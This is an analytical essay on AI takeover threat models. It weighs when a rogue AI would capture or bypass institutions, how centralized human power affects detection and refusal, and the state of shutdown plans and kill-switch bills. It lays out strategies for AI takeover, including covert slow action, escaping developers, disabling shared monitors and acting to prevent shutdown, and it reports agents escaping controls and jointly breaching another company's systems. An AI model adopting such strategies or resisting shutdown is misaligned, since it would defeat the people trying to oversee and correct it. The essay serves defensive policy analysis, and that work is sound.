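If an AI openly seized power, everyone would know whom to fight. Even Agent-5, which might well succeed in a coup, thinks one too risky while people can still switch it off. This risk gives an AI a reason to avoid coups, but not to avoid working through institutions. An AI that gives popular advice and gets its way through legal decisions may provoke very little resistance, whereas the AIs operating outside institutions in Ånestrand's scenario alarm governments enough to make them cooperate.

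Secrecy is a better reason for an AI to bypass institutions. An AI inside a company has to deal with staff who test it, monitor it and talk to journalists. In *AI 2027*, a leaked memo about Agent-4 leads to a public outcry, subpoenas from Congress and a vote on whether the company should keep using it. The AI survives by only two votes, so a takeover from inside the company is risky. An AI running on stolen chips avoids this scrutiny, although it has to hide from the police.

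An AI may also have little time to capture institutions, because developers keep replacing their models with better ones. This is why Agent-4 escapes in Ånestrand's version. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* argues that an AI that does not age might prefer to act slowly and covertly, which would favour capture, since trust takes time to earn. To pursue its goals slowly despite being replaced, an AI could make its successors share them, as Agent-4 does in the original, but only if it had enough influence over how its developer trained them.

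Capturing one government would not give an AI control of the rest of the world. In the scenario *AI 2027*, Agent-5 effectively controls the US government by 2028 but still has to make a deal with its Chinese counterpart. An AI whose machines could get their energy and materials from sunlight and seawater would not need an agreement with each country.

Human organizations might also be too slow to be worth ruling. Some of OpenBrain's staff slow the work by micromanaging AIs that are better at it than they are. In the story's later years, leaders still appear to lead, but the AI only needs them to stay out of its way, so it would lose nothing by ignoring them.

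### Large numbers of human-level AIs

Human-level AIs would need human suppliers even if they set up something like Karnofsky's headquarters, and they might not be able to capture a government either. Forethought's three routes depend on AIs that surpass top human experts. Kokotajlo and his co-authors are less demanding, and think the politics of *AI 2027* would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. That seems optimistic about the AI's chances, because lobbyists often lose, usually to other lobbyists. Powerful people would consult the AI for hours every day, and would already want to use it because they feared China. But they would also have human advisers and, in most scenarios, AIs from other companies.

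The best plan for an AI at this level might be to keep doing the work it was given. If a company let AIs do most of its research, they could influence the goals of more capable successors without controlling a factory or an army. This would capture only a small part of one institution, but it could matter more than anything the AIs could do outside the company.

### AIs well beyond human experts

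AIs that could outplan and outnegotiate any person but still needed ordinary factories would have the most to gain from capturing institutions. They might be good enough at politics to get what they asked for, but their machines would still take many months to multiply. Most of *AI 2027* describes this situation, which is also the one that worries Forethought.

Such AIs could make a lot of progress toward takeover by trading. A company they secretly controlled could legally buy land and build robots without taking over any ministry. But it would have to keep its permits and electricity for years while people noticed it becoming one of the most powerful organizations in the country. It would probably try to influence the officials who could close it down. So at this level, even an AI that began by bypassing institutions would probably need some capture before it finished.

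In that case, capturing institutions would help an AI bypass them later. According to the summary of *AI 2027*, the AI controls enough of the US government to make a shutdown very unlikely, so it can safely build robots until it is able to kill everyone and continue without humans. How long this would take depends on whether Cotra or Lee is right about robots and chip factories. If Lee is right, an AI might have to work through human institutions for decades.

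### AIs that can invent radically new technology

An AI with working molecular machines would have much less use for institutions, because it could start with one laboratory and expand faster than any government could help it expand. In Yudkowsky and Soares's story, the molecular factories may double as often as once an hour, and at that rate 17 doublings would take less than a day.

But Sable needs human institutions to reach this point. People give it nearly everything in the hope of a cure, including the chips that make it superintelligent. An AI could bypass institutions throughout only if it became this capable on hardware it already controlled or that its developer had given it for other work.

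Alexander thinks this is where Yudkowsky and Soares differ most from *AI 2027*, which he helped write. In his review on Astral Codex Ten, he says they seem to imagine a single AI that goes from harmless to dangerous too quickly for anyone to notice, while he expects many competing AIs to improve over several years. He thinks their plot assumes without justification that a new technique makes Sable much more capable when it runs on many chips at once.

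If progress is gradual, AIs will probably pass through the stage when institutions are most useful to them before they can ignore institutions. A sudden jump would let an AI skip that stage. But even Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the possibility of a jump very seriously, wrote a story in which the AI relies on human data centres for three years, and on human doctors, engineers and factory workers for part of that time.

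## Does it still matter whether human power is centralized?

Dividing power among many governments and companies makes a coup harder, because whoever seizes one does not control the rest. It is less obvious how this would help against an AI that builds its own factories, spreads a disease or takes over work by doing it more cheaply.

How people organize power still matters on all three routes. People are more likely to notice a threat if many of them look for it independently, but more likely to cut an AI off if they all act together, so neither fully centralizing power nor fully dispersing it is safest.

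### The case that it makes no difference

Spain could take an empire by capturing its ruler, but it failed against the Mapuche partly because they had no ruler to capture. An AI that wants land, energy and chips, but not obedience, has no use for a ruler, so it makes no difference to that AI whether human power is centralized. It would need the same number of factories whether it faced one world government or two hundred separate ones, and a pathogen could spread under either.

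Karnofsky argued on Cold Takes that rival AIs owned by many companies and governments would not hold each other in check if they cooperated against people. He did not expect warning signs to save people either, because in civil wars and revolutions people can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

The protection that rival AIs give depends on how likely each company's AIs are to join a takeover. Suppose ten companies each run a tenth of the world's AIs, and a takeover succeeds if the AIs of at least six companies take part. If each company's AIs have a 30 percent chance of joining, independently of the others, the takeover has about a 5 percent chance of success. If one company ran all the AIs, the chance would be 30 percent. But if each company's AIs have a 70 percent chance of joining, the chance of success is 85 percent with ten companies and 70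 percent with one.

The chances that each company's AIs turn hostile are probably not independent. Companies train their AIs on much of the same data with similar methods, so a flaw that made one company's AIs hostile could well appear in the others. If all the companies always shared such flaws, having ten companies would be no safer than having one.

AIs can work together against human instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their controls during a test and jointly broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. But these agents came from one company and were in the same test. Nobody knows whether the AIs of competing companies would cooperate against all their owners.

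The case that centralization makes no difference also leaves out uses of power besides giving orders. People look for threats, decide whom to sell chips to, and close dangerous businesses. An AI that doesn't want to rule still has to evade or overcome these efforts, and people's chances of stopping it depend on how they organize themselves.

### Weakest links and best shots

Economists have studied a similar problem with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay for them. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that the usual theory simply added up what each person contributed. He described two other possibilities. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the individual contributions, the community may get only the smallest of them,

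min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

or only the largest,

max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer called the first a weakest-link problem. For example, if each family on an island maintains one stretch of the sea wall, the water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the others are. The second is a best-shot problem. If several crews fire at an incoming missile, one hit is enough.

Keeping a rogue AI out of every country is a weakest-link problem. Suppose that 50 independent authorities could each give the AI a refuge, where it could own property through human allies and run servers without fear of shutdown. If each authority refuses with a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them refuse is

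0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

Detecting the AI is a best-shot problem, at least if one warning is enough. Suppose each authority has a probability of only 0.05 of detecting what the AI is doing. The probability that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

If power is divided among 50 authorities, at least one will probably detect the AI, even if each usually misses the threat. But at least one will probably also give the AI a refuge, even if each is fairly reliable at refusing. For a 95 percent chance that none of them offers a refuge, each would have to refuse with a probability of about 99.9 percent.

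These calculations assume that the authorities succeed or fail independently. In practice they may sign the same treaty, copy a powerful neighbour or buy the same software. The table shows what happens if the 50 authorities form groups whose members always do the same thing.

| Number of independent groups | Chance that all refuse | Chance that at least one detects the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8% | 92% |
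| 10 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 77% | 23% |
| 1 | 95% | 5% |

When authorities act alike, it is more likely that they all refuse, but less likely that any of them notices the AI. The lower chance of detection is a serious problem if they all rely on the same tools. Suppose they all use one monitoring program, and there is a one-in-three chance that the AI has disabled it. Their chance of detecting the AI falls from 92 percent to about 62 percent, and adding more authorities that use the same program could not raise it above 67 percent.

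Axios reports that Anthropic tested its monitoring system on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. The system caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. If each test had been an independent coin toss, an attack would have escaped all ten only about once in a thousand times. Running the same monitor again evidently added little protection against the attacks it was bad at catching.

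People need both to detect the AI and to refuse it. With the figures above, 50 authorities that watched and decided independently would succeed at both about 7 percent of the time, and a single world authority about 5 percent. If the 50 watched separately but acted on one common decision, they would succeed about 88 percent of the time. This assumes everyone believes the authority that raises the alarm, which is a strong assumption when the evidence is secret or comes from a rival government.

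Incentives also differ. Hirshleifer predicted that people would contribute far too little when only the best effort counts, because each can leave the job to somebody else. They would do better when the weakest effort determines the result, because anyone who shirks hurts everyone, including himself. He thought this helped explain why people often behave so unselfishly in disasters. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) had people choose their contributions one after another in games, and the results strongly supported the theory.

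Larger groups gave less encouraging results. In 1990 the economist John Van Huyck and two colleagues reported experiments in which 14 to 16 people repeatedly played a weakest-link game without talking to each other. Within a few rounds the lowest contribution in each group had fallen to the minimum allowed, because nobody wanted to pay for effort that somebody else would waste by contributing less. Governments might behave the same way. A country that expected another to sell chips to the AI would lose money by refusing to sell and gain no safety.

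### A few suppliers are easier to watch and more valuable to corrupt

An AI building its own economy needs chips and electricity, so a country with few advanced chips would be of little use to it. If only five of the 50 authorities controlled enough chips to matter, the chance that all five refused would be 77 percent, compared with 8 percent for all 50. People therefore benefit somewhat from the concentration of nearly all advanced chip production in a few plants.

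In 2024 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposed using this concentration to ensure that advanced chips run only with a valid licence. Withdrawing the licence would deprive an AI of its computing power. According to Axios, versions of the technology already exist but would need better protection against tampering. CNAS also said that the countries with access to these chips would have to coordinate so that every cutting-edge chip had the mechanism. The industry's concentration keeps this coordination problem small, but one country that didn't take part could still undermine the scheme.

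Concentration also makes each supplier a more valuable target. An AI that secretly controlled one of five equal suppliers would have 20 percent of the world's chips, compared with 2 percent if there were 50. An office that licensed every chip would be more valuable still, because whoever controlled it could switch off all the AIs helping to defend people. Even an AI that had no use for any other institution might want to capture this one. Governments could require several countries to approve each decision, but the office would then act more slowly in an emergency.

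Running an AI is much less concentrated than making chips. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, note that the sites that could run a dangerous AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to see than the sites that could have produced it. Watching the chip factories would limit how fast a rogue AI could grow but would not show where it was.

If an AI tries to take over without capturing existing institutions, concentrated infrastructure helps people resist as long as AIs depend on chips that people make, install and supply with power. Concentration would start to help the AI once machines ran most of the chip plants and power stations, since an AI that controlled the software at a few sites could control the supply of chips and power. Once AIs could replace those sites themselves, it would hardly matter who owned the old ones. Political centralization matters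 less directly, by affecting whether governments can agree to cut the AI off.

### Stopping an AI that has already spread

If people discovered a rogue AI only after it had copied itself to many countries, a single powerful government might want to act immediately. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures that the United States might be able to take alone and that might have worldwide effects. Vermeer assumes that the AI is an imminent and catastrophic threat, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting power to one data centre.

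The most violent measure would be to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, which would produce electromagnetic pulses that can damage electronics and power grids. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take

(0.1 × 150,000,000) ÷ 100,000 = 150

explosions. Nobody knows how much equipment these would disable, and there is probably no way to find out without trying it. People would lose electricity and communications that they needed to fight the AI, and other nuclear powers might think they were under attack and retaliate. Vermeer doubts that this would be a workable option.

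A worldwide internet shutdown would do less physical damage, but it would be extremely difficult. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points, where networks connect, and more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. It has few central points whose failure would stop the whole network, and many of the companies that run its main routes are outside the United States. A shutdown would also disrupt banks, public safety and much else. At best it would stop the AI from spreading and coordinating, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet.

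Vermeer considers specialized AI more promising, though still highly speculative. One kind of program would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and another would find and delete copies of it. The defenders could have a great advantage because they could give their programs whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the computing power it could steal. But a program independent enough to defeat a rogue AI might itself be hard to control, and one with strict limits might lose.

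The harm each of the three measures would cause is closely connected to who would have to agree to it. The United States could launch the nuclear weapons without asking anyone, which is the main reason to consider such a destructive plan. An internet shutdown would disrupt everyone's lives without destroying their equipment, but it would need the help of companies and governments in many countries. Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to be reliable, that countries should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters even more. His assessment has little bearing on a rogue AI that people discover while it occupies only a few sites, since local measures might stop it.

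RAND has also tried to find out how American officials would decide what to do. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) describe four exercises that began in spring 2025. In all, about 50 people, including current and former officials, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the scenario, the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack and have spread around the world.

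The participants wanted very different responses depending on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted to prevent it from taking further action, for instance against Taiwan. If a rogue AI had attacked, they wanted China's immediate help to secure computer networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. A government that wrongly blamed China early on could therefore lose the help it needed soon afterward.

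This weakens the hopeful calculation about detection. Fifty governments might all notice something wrong but disagree about what it was, especially if each suspected the others. The participants found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and better defending critical infrastructure. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down dangerous machines and had no adequate plan for doing so. RAND's researchers invented the scenario, so the exercises are evidence of how unprepared officials felt, but not of how likely such an attack is.

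*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found that the confusion could start even earlier, because governments and companies have no shared understanding of which warning signs matter, and the companies' safety frameworks set no clear threshold at which losing control of an AI becomes an emergency. The report recommends common criteria for detection, better tracking of computing resources, protection for whistleblowers and regular practice. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI gains control of significant resources before anyone notices. Better detection early on would therefore help more than an elaborate shutdown plan later.

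### Shutdown plans in late 2026

No single switch can turn off AI. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) explains that people can interrupt a system at several levels, for example by blocking its connections or disconnecting anything from one chip to an entire data centre. Different organizations control different levels, and broader measures usually disrupt more unrelated work. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its operator's knowledge may require several measures at once, so several organizations would have to act together.

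AI companies are best placed to act early, while the AI is still running on their computers. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI introduced a system that alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous. Staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is encouraging, but the company designed the system after it knew what this attack looked like.

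Governments are less prepared. Colgan and colleagues consider a moderately dangerous AI that its developer cannot switch off, running at a site that investigators can identify. They conclude that American officials could not legally cut its power fast enough. Officials would first have to find the right building, and they would probably need a court order if its operator refused to help. Some of the legal powers they might use are untested, and data centres have backup power. Colgan and colleagues criticise current proposals for concentrating on who may order a shutdown and neglecting how anyone would carry it out.

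The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the House of Representatives, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down its AI. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

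The bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. It probably would not have covered the Hugging Face breach, which began during a test of an unreleased model. The bill was still in committee in late November. In September the Senate had blocked an attempt to use unanimous consent to advance another shutdown bill, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

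California may move sooner. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announces recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and require companies to prepare for one. An order would take effect before a court had reviewed it. The recommendations are not binding, and the state does not have this power yet (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) reports that California's experts acknowledge that models already running on independent servers elsewhere would be hard to disable.

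These plans would work best on an AI in a known place that belonged to a cooperative company. They would be much less useful once agents could keep copies running under many different owners. When METR and AISI last tested agents, they doubted that agents could do this in real conditions. Until agents can, it helps people that a few large companies run the most capable models, because only those companies need a working shutdown procedure. Once agents can, even a company with perfect control of its own computers could do nothing about the copies elsewhere.

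### Separate defences and shared warnings against disease

Independent authorities can limit the damage from one bad decision. During the 1918 influenza pandemic, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. New Zealand's administration in neighbouring Western Samoa let infected passengers land, and about a fifth of the population died. If one careless official had been in charge of all the islands, both populations might have suffered.

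Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link problem, so independence helps less. In 2003 several states in northern Nigeria stopped vaccinating children against polio because of rumours that the vaccine was unsafe. Polio then spread from Nigeria to about twenty countries that had eliminated it. Their own vaccination programmes did not fully protect them from a decision they had no authority over.

Detection works better when many people can do it. Early in February 2020, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a faulty test for the new coronavirus. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but for most of that month they needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration. Researchers in Seattle who had been collecting samples for a flu study tested for the virus without permission and found that it was spreading in their area. The CDC's mistake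 had made detection fail across the country, and an independent group partly made up for it.

An early warning is of little use if nobody can act on it in time. Scientists in Botswana and South Africa quickly identified the Omicron variant of the coronavirus in November 2021 and told the rest of the world, but within two months it had reached most countries. Many governments responded by banning flights from southern Africa, which gave other countries a reason to keep quiet about the next variant. This makes Hirshleifer's problem worse, because those who detect a threat pay for the work and may also suffer for announcing it, while everyone else benefits.

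People would be safest from an engineered pathogen if they could protect themselves locally and share warnings quickly. The filters and sensors that Buterin proposes could work this way, since thousands of towns and building owners could install them without waiting for a national decision. But if all the sensors used the same software to recognize viruses, a single error or act of sabotage could make them all miss the pathogen.

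On the biological route, the AI doesn't need to capture a centralized government, but such a government can help the AI by making everyone repeat the same mistake. People benefit from living in separate communities with their own food and power supplies, and from a shared system for distributing warnings and medicines. Living apart would stop protecting them once an AI had enough machines to search for survivors and no longer needed human workers.

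### Why nobody can slow down alone

If AIs are displacing people through competition, a company or country that slows down alone may fall behind, as in Critch's stories. Britain's government made a similar argument when it rejected a proposed emergency power to shut down AI. It said blocking models at home would not stop others from building or misusing them abroad, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*.

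The same argument is common in the United States, although the US has far more influence over the industry than Britain does. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* describes bills in Congress that would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Critics say slowing down would weaken American competitiveness, and an executive order has already ruled out mandatory licences for new models. It is hard to see why other countries would slow down first if the leading one will not.

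Slowing down AI development is harder than maintaining Hirshleifer's sea wall. A family that neglects its stretch of the wall gets flooded too, whereas an AI company that ignores a pause can take its rivals' customers long before it suffers any harm. If each of five companies had an independent 90 percent chance of keeping a voluntary promise to pause, the chance that all five would keep it is only 59 percent. One company's breach could persuade the rest to abandon the pause.

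Having fewer competitors would help, since two companies can watch each other more easily than twenty can, but Carvalho's worry about monopoly limits how far this can go. A common rule for all companies would avoid that problem, provided that independent inspectors enforced it. Governments would need a similar arrangement, perhaps a treaty that let each country inspect the others' data centres.

Centralized decision-making could help people most against this kind of takeover, because independent decisions drive the process. But an authority that could slow down every company would also be the most useful institution for an AI to influence. If its inspectors relied on AIs to tell them whether companies were obeying its rules, those AIs could in practice decide how well the rules worked.

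Central authority would help people only while officials could check what companies were doing and enforce orders without the cooperation of the AIs they were trying to restrain. Once officials needed that cooperation, central authority would help the AIs, and breaking it up would not restore human control if every smaller authority also depended on AIs. This could happen even if AIs were no more capable than human experts, as long as they were numerous and had taken over enough of the work.
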